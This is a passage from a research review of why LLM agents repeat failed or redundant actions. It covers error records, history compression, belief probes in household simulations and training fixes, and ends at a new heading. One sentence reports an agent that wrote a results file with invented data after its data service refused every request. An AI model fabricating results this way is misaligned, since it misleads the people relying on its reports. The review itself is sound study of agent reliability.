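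Yang's evidence for the first assumption comes from Verdent, a commercial coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software-repair tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, three should have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to contamination and, assuming eight steps per task, calculates that each step was 7.1 times as likely to fail after a failed attempt. The model reproduces the 81.2% almost exactly because Yang chose its one adjustable number to match that result, so the match doesn't test the model. Yang also takes Verdent's phrase "three consecutive attempts" to mean that the failed attempts stayed in the context.

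A simpler explanation is that some tasks are harder than others, so the tasks left after a first attempt are mostly hard ones. Yang's comparison with USEagent, a coding agent that began every attempt afresh, supports this. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first try and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if the attempts had been independent. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty, which presumably varied for Verdent as well. Verdent recovered about 21% of its initial failures in two retries, and USEagent recovered about 24% in four. The systems and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but these figures give no reason to think that the old failures hurt Verdent.

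*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested fresh contexts directly and found no benefit, but the test was too small and too hard to provide much evidence. One of 20 attempts succeeded in one condition, and none of 20 succeeded in the other. A fresh context did change how runs failed.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, compared removing a failed call with keeping it across 13 larger open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters. In both cases the harness added a note containing the call, its error and an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop. In short invented scenarios, the choice made little difference for most models but a large one for Llama. When an error was permanent, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling the tool in 95% of cases with the ordinary record. That fell to 2% when the harness removed the failed call and left only the note,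 and rose to 100% when the harness kept the call and put the note in a new user message.

The researchers traced this in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which seemed to rely on its own failed calls as the signal to stop. Once the failed call was no longer in the transcript, even a note telling the model not to call any tool again had no effect. The model usually stopped after seeing two or three of its own failures, the opposite of the compounding that Gumaan found in smaller models.

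Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into real coding sessions, where the history contains more information that an agent might need. Qwen3.6-27B took the right next action in 57.8% of 90 cases when the failed call was kept and 45.6% when it was removed. The difference for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. Deleting a failure may therefore remove information the agent could use, even when the harness describes what went wrong, though the 90 cases came from only six sessions.

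### A puzzle where worse observations helped

If an unchanged context keeps an agent in a loop, even a false observation might break the loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* reports something like this in its lockbox experiments. The box has four joints, and whether each can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has 20 moves to work out these dependencies and free a target joint.

OpenAI's o1, acting through a robot arm, solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact written list of the joints' positions. It reached that rate after 11 moves with images and 15 with the list, even though it misread the result of a move about 22% of the time with images and 5% of the time with the list.

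The researchers suspected that the misreadings helped, so they tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o. After each move, the simulation reported the opposite of the true outcome with a fixed probability. With accurate reports, the model solved 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved about two-thirds, or 2.85 times as many. Its success rate fell when the share of false reports rose further. The study defined a loop as any sequence of at least three moves that recurred within a trial. Loops were rarest when 40% of the reports were false, and more loops went with less success (r = −0.69).

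This fits Gumaan's rule that the context has to change after a failure, since a false report makes the next step look different from the last. But the correlation does not show that the loops caused the failures, because a failed trial uses all 20 moves and so gives a sequence more chances to recur than a successful trial, which can end early. There were only 30 trials at each noise level, and both models are several generations old.

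### Is the harness at fault?

Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in the harness and not in the model's grasp of error messages. The evidence for blaming the harness is good for small models, because changing the record changed how often the same model repeated itself. But it does not follow that the model's grasp of error messages is sound, since a model that ignored them would also have a meaning term near zero. On tool calls, five of the six models gave the call at least as high a probability after a message reporting failure as after one reporting success. A model that used the message well could overcome the tendency to copy the failed call, even if that call remained in the transcript.

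The copying term also depends partly on the model. With identical transcripts, it fell from 21.7 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to 16.1 in the middle one and 11.7 in the largest. Training also matters. In the games study, Gumaan tested the published versions of OLMo 2 1B from each stage of its training, keeping the format of the record the same. The version trained only to predict text already had a negative gain on failed moves. Most of the effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

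Neither of Gumaan's papers tested a frontier model. A line drawn through the six tool-calling models would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan gives this number mainly to warn against relying on it, because leaving out any one model moves it to between 20 and 79 billion.

Woo and colleagues have since measured the corrective gain in larger models and found a positive average of about half a nat per token. A failure record made the failed call more likely in only about 12% of cases. Model size may not fully explain these results, because many of the failed calls in their scenarios were sensible requests that hit a temporary fault, and the models were probably inclined to make them anyway. In the games, even very small models became less likely to take an action they already favored after it failed.

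A positive gain is also not always an improvement, because the right response to a temporary fault is to make the same call again. With the ordinary error record, five of the six models in Woo and colleagues' first study did this in at most 37% of cases, and one never did.

Larger models can still repeat failed calls often. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted identical repeats by Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger commercial model, on two sets of questions that required tools. When the model planned one step at a time, it repeated a call in 30% to 45% of tasks, often after an error or an empty result. When it planned the whole sequence in advance, the rates fell to 1.9% and 5.9%. The way a harness organises the work can therefore change how often a larger model repeats itself. The study does not show that copying caused the repeats, because it did not vary the record of the failed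 call, and an agent that plans everything in advance has fewer occasions to react badly to a failure.

Woo and colleagues also tried their note on a working coding agent whose data service refused every request. With the ordinary error record, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests per run with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B, and it sometimes wrote a results file with invented data. With a note that retrying would not help, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Besides rearranging the record, the note supplied the conclusion that the agent had failed to draw from the error. The harness could supply that conclusion only for errors its rules covered. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tools that fail on purpose, those rules produced the right advice for 29.8% of the visible errors and no advice for 66.3%.

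## Repeated tool calls in CodeGym when the history is shortened

In the experiments on failed tool calls, researchers removed text from the record on purpose. In a long run the harness has to remove text anyway, and the records of successful calls are lost along with those of failed ones. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, measured how often agents repeat tool calls under these conditions, then trained several models to repeat them less.

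The main test, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Most runs used Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding and a limit of 30 turns. Whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary. The same model wrote the summary and was instructed to preserve exact values, tool results and the actions already taken.

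To apply the *DeLoop* rule for exact repeats, a program gives step t the signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where aₜ is the call, oₜ is the observation, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeat. Unlike Loop Ratio, which measures wasted actions, it treats a run with one repeat the same as a run with twenty.

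In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server starting from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. Some steps later it ran the same search twice more and got the same answer each time, because it had not marked the server as visited. The loop ended when the agent eventually marked it. The second and third searches are exact repeats under this rule.

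### How much shortening adds

Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs even with its full history, and about twice as often once the harness began to summarise:

| How the harness keeps the history | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summary above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Old messages dropped above 4,096 tokens | 65.3% | 18.0% |
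| Summary with a trace of every executed call | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% |
| Older steps stored and retrieved when relevant | 42.7% | 27.7% |

Several of these rows come from a single run through 300 tasks, so a gap of three or four points between them could be due to chance. The gap between the first two rows is far too large to be explained that way.

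Between the eleventh and fifteenth steps, 32.8% of actions were repeats with summaries, compared with 11.3% with the full history. The length of the runs therefore doesn't explain the rise in repeats, although runs with summaries were longer (15.0 steps on average, compared with 12.2) and gave agents more chances to repeat themselves.

When the history was shortened, exact repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions, while near-duplicates, such as the same call with one argument slightly changed, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. With the full history, near-duplicates were more common in the tasks that Qwen3-8B solved, so many of them were probably ordinary exploration rather than retries of a failed idea.

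Summaries also raised the loop rate for two larger Qwen3 models and three Gemini models, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, which looped in about 44% of runs either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models with its full history, in 21.3% of runs, but had the largest increase. On the 139 tasks where the harness compressed its history, 61.9% of runs contained a loop, 1.9 times the 33.1% rate on the same tasks with the full history. The ratio is 2.9 when compared with the full-history rate across all tasks, but this exaggerates the effect because the harness compresses only the longer runs, which loop more often anyway.

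Compressing the history does not always hurt stronger models more than weaker ones. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, found that compression hardly changed the behaviour of its strongest group. In a weaker group, which tended to stop early, the share of long repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

The CodeGym thresholds are also extreme. For the Gemini models, the harness began summarising at 1,400 tokens, roughly two pages of text, because their runs were otherwise too short to trigger compression. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compression in 9.7% of real coding sessions, counting only cases where the context shrank by 64,000 tokens or more. The CodeGym results are therefore much better evidence of what happens when records go missing than of how often this happens to agents in real use.

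### With and without the record

To test whether the missing records cause the repeats, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories, each ending after a compression, just before Qwen3-8B chose an action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the record was included and 48.8% of the time when it was left out.

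This is strong evidence for the harness explanation, since the model, the task and the moment were the same and only the record changed. The form of the record mattered little. In a second test, at 150 points where the agent had looped, the model repeated the call 15.3% of the time when the context held the original text, 16.5% when the summary held a one-line note of the action and its result, and 43.3% when there was no record.

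The model's choice depended on what had happened with the call, not just on whether the history mentioned it. When a note said that the agent had proposed an action but not run it, the chance of the model choosing that action was almost unchanged, at about 74%. A record of a completed run cut the chance to 16.5%. When an earlier run of the call had returned a different result, which made checking again reasonable, the model still repeated the call in 51.7% of samples.

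Gumaan's small models, by contrast, became more likely to repeat a call after the harness recorded it. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Gumaan tested failed calls and much smaller models, whereas many of the calls in CodeGym worked and returned a result. Both studies found that deleting the record altogether leads to more repeats.

### Repeats with the record in view

Missing records can't explain all of the loops. In 25.2% of runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in the context. This is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history. In a further 32.1% of runs with summaries, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Compression therefore added this second group to a rate of looping that was there anyway.

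A rough calculation shows how this fits with the 3.3% figure. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of a repeat at every step, independently, the chance of at least one in 12 steps would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹² ≈ 33%

This is only an illustration, because the real chance varies from step to step and depends on more than the latest call. Even so, a model can use its record well at almost every step and still loop in about a third of its runs.

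Asking for better records of past actions helped little. The loop rate was 52.0% when the summary included a trace of every executed call and 62.7% with a ledger of tried actions. This may be because the same 8B model had to write the ledger and left out calls or recorded them incorrectly, whereas the researchers supplied an accurate note in their 150-point test. But an action trace was no better for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which looped in 64.4% of compressed runs with a trace and 47.1% with an ordinary summary.

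*LongPuzzleBench* (2026), which tests agents on visual puzzles, suggests another reason. After a failed attempt, the agents usually changed their first move, yet 79% of retries ended in the same dead end. Agents with the full history reached that dead end at least as often as agents without the history. All 24 summaries of the failed attempts gave the wrong cause, such as a click that had not registered, when the agent had actually used up the free holes. A list of past actions can prevent an exact repeat without correcting the mistaken idea behind it.

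### What a better summary can repair

Some of the added repeats may be sensible. The *DeLoop* rule compares each call with the whole run, including parts the model can no longer read. If the harness removes a file's contents from the history and the agent opens the file again, the rule counts this as a loop, even though reopening the file may be the only way to get the information back.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) found this pattern in software repair with the model Kimi K2.7. Almost all the extra steps after compression were spent rereading files. Methods that dropped tool outputs added about four to five rereads per task, while summaries added 2.35. The paper suggests that a plausible summary discourages the agent from checking the original. If so, fewer repeats are not always better, because the agent may be acting on an inaccurate summary.

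Recovering lost information can take so many actions that an agent fails its task. In a case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents had eight actions to finish a repair after their history was compressed. When the summary named a helper function that the agent had already found, the agent could start editing on its second action. When the summary left it out, the agent used four actions to find the function again and ran out before completing the fix. In *T1* (2026), a project that trained agents for terminal work, a configuration mistake made 98.3% of full summaries fail in one series of runs. The agents redid completed work, and their runs grew from 22 to 30 turns on average.

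If summaries cause these problems, improving them should help an unchanged model. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared summaries with intact history in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications that an agent operates through code. They restored the same moment in a run and let the model MiniMax-M3 continue for five actions, either with the recent history intact or with a new summary in its place. With the summary, the first action produced an error about 11 percentage points more often. Repeated calls were only 3 points more common at the first action, but the difference was larger from the second action onward.

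The researchers then used such comparisons to rewrite the instructions for the summary. MiniMax-M3's success rate rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compression. The same instructions raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its result with the full history.

In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and compared continuations at 197 compressions. Of these, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 11 reduced its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. After the researchers adapted the instructions, success on the AppWorld test rose from 78.6% to 84.7%, about the same as the 84.1% without compression. Runs still took 16.6 steps, compared with 12.1 with the full history.

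These results are good evidence that a harness can restore lost success without changing the model. They are less encouraging about repeated work, since Luna still needed over a third more steps. In CodeGym, even a perfect summary would presumably leave Qwen3-8B near the 29.0% repetition rate of its full-history runs, so the harness accounts for much of the repetition but not all.

### Refusing repeats and prompting reflection

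Chen and colleagues tried a duplicate blocker, which refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. This cut the loop rate to 5.7%, counting only the calls that ran. But the blocker gave the agent no alternative, and the agent kept proposing repeats, so it still used 14.7 steps per task and solved 25.3% of tasks, practically the same as before.

If the self-monitoring explanation is right, an alert should reduce looping. Chen and colleagues added a detector for when the agent was stuck and tried two kinds of alert. One was a plain reminder, and the other was Reflexion, which has the model write a critique of its own behaviour before acting again. The loop rate was 58.7% with the reminder and 55.3% with Reflexion, close to the original 57.3%.

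However, loop rate is a poor measure of these controls. An alert that arrives after the first repeat can't undo it, so the run counts as a loop even if the agent recovers at once. The number of steps is more informative, but it also barely changed, at 14.6 with Reflexion and 14.9 with the reminder. Task success did not improve. Telling this model that it was stuck was not enough, which is evidence against the idea that it loops only because it fails to notice. An 8B model may also be too weak to write a useful critique, so we can't infer much from this result about how a stronger agent would respond.

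### Training on the agent's own loops

Since neither records nor alerts removed the loops, Chen and colleagues changed the model. Their method takes its training examples from runs in which the agent looped and later escaped. Each example has three parts:

- x, the history just before the repeated call
- y⁻, the repeated call, which the model should avoid
- y⁺, the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call, which the model should prefer

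In the server task, y⁻ is the repeated search and y⁺ is the call that marks the server as visited. A program can find such pairs without knowing whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

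Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the gap between escape and repeat widens relative to the original model. This can happen even if the escape becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the repeat falls faster.

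That is roughly what happened. In the training logs, the average log-probability of the escape fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1, while the repeat's fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The loop rate with summaries dropped from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shortened from 15.0 to 4.7 steps. The share of runs that looped on a call still in the context also fell, from 25.2% to 3.2%. So neither the original model's size nor what it could read made its repeats unavoidable.

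The change was already in the weights before the run began, so this isn't within-task learning. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the trained model chose the repeat in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%. It chose the recorded escape about as often as before. Often it stopped instead of repeating a call, and it submitted an answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

An agent that does very little will rarely repeat itself, and the paper turns this into a simple bound. Suppose that every action after the first compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, because the context does not show whether the agent has taken it before. If the agent makes at most ε repeats per run on average, its expected number of such actions, W, satisfies

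E[W] ≤ ε / δ

With δ at 5%, an agent that averages 0.2 repeats can take only four actions on average. In one variant with a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%. The main version did better because its repeats also became rarer at any given point in a run. In steps 11 to 15, they fell from 32.8% to 7.0% of actions.

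Training can also penalise repeats directly. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeated call, the loop rate fell to 15.0%. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise any step that returns an observation already seen in the run, even if the action was new. In an environment where every impossible action gets the same reply, this also discourages an agent from trying one impossible action after another, which a penalty on repeated calls would miss. But it would also penalise an agent waiting for a build to finish each time the agent checked and the status was unchanged.

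### Do loops cause failure?

Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without loops for six Qwen3 and Gemini models, and the runs with loops failed more often in all six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs failed, compared with 12% of the others. With Qwen3-8B, the rates were 85% and 68%. This doesn't establish that the loops caused the additional failures, because a hard task makes failure more likely and also keeps the agent working longer, which gives it more opportunities to repeat a call.

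Reducing the loops is a better test, and it gave different results for different models:

| Model | Solved with full history | Solved with summaries | Solved with summaries after training | Steps with summaries, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.0% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.7% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

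For the 8B model, loops look mainly like a sign of trouble. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained version answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of those runs in 2.7 steps, and the original model solved the same share in 13.0 steps, so removing the extra steps did not change the success rate on these tasks.

Training could also raise the success rate while the model kept looping. Qwen3-8B trained only on pairs from other environments solved 31.3% of the CodeGym tasks but still looped in 55.3% of runs. DeLoop-Mix, which adds those pairs to the CodeGym ones, had a loop rate of 10.1% and a success rate of 30.3%. The pairs from other environments presumably taught the model something useful besides avoiding repeats.

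After training, the two larger models recovered about seven of the nine points they had lost to compression. This may be because a stronger model can make good use of the steps it no longer wastes. But the training also differed, so size may not be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B was trained on 8,000 pairs from its own runs, and the larger models on only about 2,300 each. When the researchers trained the 14B model on the 8B model's pairs instead, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, but it solved 44.3% of tasks, no more than before training. When they trained the 8B model on the 14B model's pairs, it looped in 35.0% of runs and solved 28.7% of tasks. Both models solved more tasks with the 14B model's smaller set of pairs than with the 8B model's, even though they also looped more.

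The larger models therefore probably failed some tasks because loops used up their steps, but the loop rate alone does not reliably predict how many tasks an agent will solve.

Results outside CodeGym fit this view. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 web-research questions, DeLoop-Mix cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2%, but accuracy stayed the same. In AppWorld, the share of runs with loops fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, and success also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. But in ALFWorld, a simulated household, the 32B model trained only on CodeGym pairs looped less (54.5%, down from 64.9%) and succeeded more often (42.5%, up from 33.6%).

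Training on CodeGym pairs alone also reduced repeats in a different harness. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, unproductive duplicate calls fell from 16.6 to 6.9 per task.

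## Household agents that see a change and keep the old belief

In CodeGym, Qwen3-8B sometimes repeated a call whose result was still in its context. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what a model believes when this happens. They ran most of their tests in the ALFWorld household simulation, where an agent types commands such as "open fridge 1" and reads a short description of the result. A typical task is to put a clean apple in the fridge. The agent has to remember where it has seen things, and a failed command returns only "Nothing happens".

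In one trace, an agent that needs a knife arrives at a countertop, and the observation lists a knife there. The agent then writes that it still needs to find a knife and starts another search. The researchers call this form of persistent false belief observational neglect, and they report that it was the main kind of failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs, for both prompted and trained agents.

### Reading a belief from a yes-or-no question

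To measure a belief, the researchers paused the run and added a question to the end of the history, such as whether the key is in the box. They then compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer:

s(h, q) = ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)

Here h is the history, q is the question, and ℓ is the raw score that the model gives a word before the scores become probabilities. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history contains, so the researchers subtracted the result for the same question with an empty history, h₀:

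A(h, q) = y · [s(h, q) − s(h₀, q)]

The value of y is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", so A is positive when the model leans towards the right answer and negative when it leans towards the wrong one. To check the probe, the researchers compared it with what the agent wrote next in 100 cases. The two agreed 96% of the time when the agent's text implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes".

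Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases of observational neglect from trained agents and asked the question at three points. Before the action, A was close to zero, so the model had no strong preference. After the action, but before its result, the model strongly favored the wrong answer. The observation weakened this preference only a little, and on average the model still favored the wrong answer. They call this belief inertia.

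The way they chose the cases almost guarantees the last of these results. In every case, the agent's next piece of reasoning had ignored the observation, and the probe's output nearly always matches that reasoning. The timing of the wrong belief is more informative. The model seems to assume an outcome as soon as it acts, before it has read anything about what happened. Because the cases were all chosen as failures, they can't show how often an ordinary observation fails to correct such an assumption.

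Agents trained to imitate demonstrations and agents trained by reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning made agents better at the tasks. In scenarios it had not trained on, Qwen2.5-3B solved 50.7% of ALFWorld tasks after learning from demonstrations and 70.8% after the better of two kinds of reinforcement learning. But when the reinforcement-trained agents overlooked an observation, their beliefs changed in much the same way as those of the agents trained on demonstrations. The trained models were all small, with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters.

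The researchers also cut the history down to its last two turns, which kept the observation contradicting the belief but left little text around it. The agent still held the wrong belief in 95% of the cases. This is good evidence that the harness did not cause these failures by deleting the observation or burying it in a long transcript.

### Supplying the correct belief

Next, the researchers added a description of the environment's true state to the history in the same cases. The model's answers shifted to the correct belief, and both kinds of agent completed markedly more tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents could reason well enough to succeed once they had the right belief.

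Adding a sentence to the context did change what the agents did, which counts against the strongest version of the idea that agents cannot learn within a task. In the knife example, the agent had already observed the fact it needed but didn't draw the conclusion from it. However, a description of the true state can include facts the agent has never observed, and these may account for some of the extra successes. The description also has to come from the simulator, much as Serval's reminders had to come from a program that knew the count.

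The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the agent work out the correct belief for itself. Before choosing what to do next, the agent writes down what it expected from its last action, compares this with the observation, and revises a short description of the environment. In the knife example, it would note that there is a knife on the countertop and keep that fact for later steps.

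The researchers tried EVU in ALFWorld, in VirtualHome, another household simulation, and in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. These are the shares of tasks solved without and with EVU, again in scenarios absent from training:

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
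| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on demonstrations | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Averaged over all the tests, EVU added 10.4 percentage points when the model learned the procedure in training and 3.3 points when the model was only prompted to follow it. The large improvements all came from small open models. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than the trained models, and its gain in ALFWorld was about three tasks out of 134.

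Prompting DeepSeek V3.2 to reconsider its reasoning several times worked less well than EVU. The model wrote more than it did with EVU but solved only 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, slightly fewer than with the ordinary prompt. General reminders also did little to stop loops in CodeGym. Wang and colleagues argue that EVU does better because the model commits to a prediction before it sees the result, which makes a surprise easy to spot. But in their main equations and prompts, the model already has the observation when it writes what it expected. The comparison may still help, but the model can fit its stated expectation to what it has just read.

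EVU also shortens the context, because the written belief replaces the old observations. MEM1, an earlier method, condenses the history similarly but has no step for comparing expectation with result. It solved 64.9% of the ScienceWorld tasks. If the MEM1 agent had the same model and training as the agents in the bottom row of the table, then about two-thirds of the gain from 52.8% to 70.8% came from condensing the history and one-third from the rest of EVU. An agent that relies on a written belief can also write down something false and carry it forward.

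### Five kinds of redundant action

Since the unnecessary search for a knife is not a repeat, counting such actions requires a broader definition. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, call an action redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing that matters to the task and does not prepare for a later step. They judge each action by what the agent could have known beforehand, so a search of an unexplored drawer is not redundant just because the drawer turns out to be empty. They sort redundant actions into five kinds:

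- Re-observation: gathering facts that the agent has already observed.
- Unnecessary search: exploring further after the target's location is known, as in the knife trace.
- Unnecessary manipulation: making an irrelevant or harmful change, such as removing an object from its correct place.
- Failed retry: attempting the same thing again without dealing with the cause of the failure, such as trying a locked door without finding the key.
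- Repeated operation: doing something that is already done, such as opening an open door.

A retry counts as a failed retry if the agent has not dealt with the cause of the earlier failure, whether it repeats the command exactly or varies it. Picking up several objects in a row is not redundant if the task needs them all.

LAMB itself is a memory system built on Qwen3-8B. It stores the agent's belief as lists of numbers instead of text. One part holds what the agent has learned so far, and eight others hold competing guesses about what it has not seen, such as whether a mug is in the cabinet or the sink. After each action, the system scores each guess by how well it predicted the outcome:

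εᵢ = log pᵢ(r) − (1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ(r)

In this formula, r is the outcome, pᵢ(r) is the probability that guess i gave it, and K is the number of guesses. A guess that predicted the outcome better than average gets a positive score, and the system uses these scores when it revises the guesses. LAMB makes EVU's comparison numerically and, unlike EVU, makes the prediction before the result.

In ScienceWorld, 35.55% of the ordinary Qwen3-8B agent's actions were redundant, compared with 9.45% of LAMB's. This difference reflects training as well as memory, because Ding and colleagues had trained LAMB for these tasks but not the ordinary agent, which solved only 1.5% of them. In ALFWorld, the ordinary agent solved 24.0% of tasks within 30 actions and LAMB solved 92.5%. A trained version whose model received nothing from the memory still solved 80.0%.

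PABU, another trained agent, keeps its memory as text, which makes it a fairer comparison. In ScienceWorld, it wasted 4.66% of its actions, even less than LAMB, but solved only 61.5% of tasks, compared with LAMB's 83.5%. Ding and colleagues attribute the low waste to PABU stopping early on complex tasks, before redundant actions could build up. In ALFWorld, 34.1% of PABU's actions were redundant, about twice LAMB's 16.4%. Failed retries alone made up 20.06% of PABU's actions, while LAMB made none.

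The researchers argue that a text summary typically records that the agent took an action but often loses whether it failed, or why. In a separate test, they gave a language model PABU's memory and asked it which of four observations the agent had made eight steps earlier. It was right 33% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while with the full history it was always right. PABU's summaries clearly lose information, though the test covered what the agent had seen at a place, not failed actions. In CodeGym, however, a one-line text note of an action and its result prevented repeats about as well as the original record did, so the problem seems to be what PABU writes down, not its use of text.

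A strong model may not need a special memory for these tasks. With a plain transcript and no training for ALFWorld, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.5% of the tasks within 30 actions, five percentage points more than LAMB. LAMB did better in ScienceWorld, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 72.5%. Neither study probed Gemini's beliefs, so it might still have belief inertia, but this can't often make it fail in ALFWorld.

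### Training the agent during the run

EVU and LAMB both leave the model's weights unchanged during a task. If agents fail because what they read has no lasting effect on them, training them as they work might help. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Time Like the Present* with a method they call agentic test-time training (aTTT).

Every five steps, the system takes some text from the current run and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising

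L = −Σᵢ log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gives to each token, and x is the text, which can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, its latest observation or a summary of its progress. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The adapter keeps these changes until the run ends, when the system resets it.

This formula doesn't depend on whether an action worked. Training makes the chosen text more likely, including any failed actions it contains. This resembles the copying that Gumaan found, except that it works through the weights instead of the context. The agent may then repeat a failed action, which puts it into the text for the next update and makes it even more likely. In failed runs, the text used for updates became repetitive early and stayed that way.

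To weaken this loop, aTTT gives repeated text less influence. For each token, it counts how often the three-token phrases around it appeared in earlier updates, takes the largest count, f, and multiplies the token's loss by

w = max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f))

A token in a new phrase counts fully, one in a phrase seen once before counts half, and no token's weight falls below 5%. When a familiar sentence contains a new object, the model can still learn from the new part. On failed runs, the KL divergence between the updated model's predictions and the original model's rose above 2.0 without this weighting and stayed below 0.5 with it.

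Qwen3.5-9B had the best result in ALFWorld, where training with the correction raised its success rate from 50.7% to 55.7%, or about seven more tasks out of 140. Training without the correction reached 53.1%, and with only three runs of each version, the gap between corrected and uncorrected training could be due to chance. Uncorrected training rarely lowered the success rate much below the untrained agent's, so the effect of the self-training loop is clearer in the model's predictions than in its success rate.

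On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, aTTT raised Qwen3.5-9B from 35.6% to 38.4% and Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8% to 62.7%. Qwen3.5-27B gained little in ALFWorld, where its text was much less repetitive. The method also did little for Qwen3.5-4B, which often repeated its previous action or wrote commands that the environment could not read. That model solved 1.9% of the household tasks without aTTT and no more than 4.8% with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that aTTT mainly preserves abilities a model already has and does not teach it new ones. They tested only open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

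One of their traces shows how an agent can fail at a task within its abilities. Qwen3.5-9B has to put two bars of soap in the garbage can. By step 6, it has found both on a countertop. It picks up one and tries to pick up the other, but nothing happens, presumably because it can hold only one object. Without aTTT, it puts the first bar back, picks up the second, puts that back too, and keeps swapping them until the 50-step limit without ever going to the garbage can. With aTTT, the first eight steps are the same, but the agent then carries the first bar to the garbage can, returns for the second and finishes at step 14.

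The timing doesn't fit an agent learning from a failed action. With an update every five steps, the only update before the two runs diverge would have come at step 5, and the agent did not try to pick up the second bar until step 8. The update may have changed the agent's behaviour without giving it any information about that failure.

The updates might help simply by making the agent act differently, much as false observations helped GPT-4o out of loops in the lockbox puzzle. With aTTT, the agents' actions varied more from one run of a task to the next, and most of the changes came at points where the original model did not strongly favour any one option. But the content of the updates may also matter. Qwen3.5-9B solved 54.3% of the household tasks when it trained on summaries of its progress and 49.3% when the harness put the same kind of summary in its prompt. The prompted agent's weights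 were not changed, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of changing the weights. Training the adapter on text from an unrelated run would be a better test, because if the agent still escaped its loops, it could not have learned how from its own experience.

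## False beliefs written into an agent's own notes

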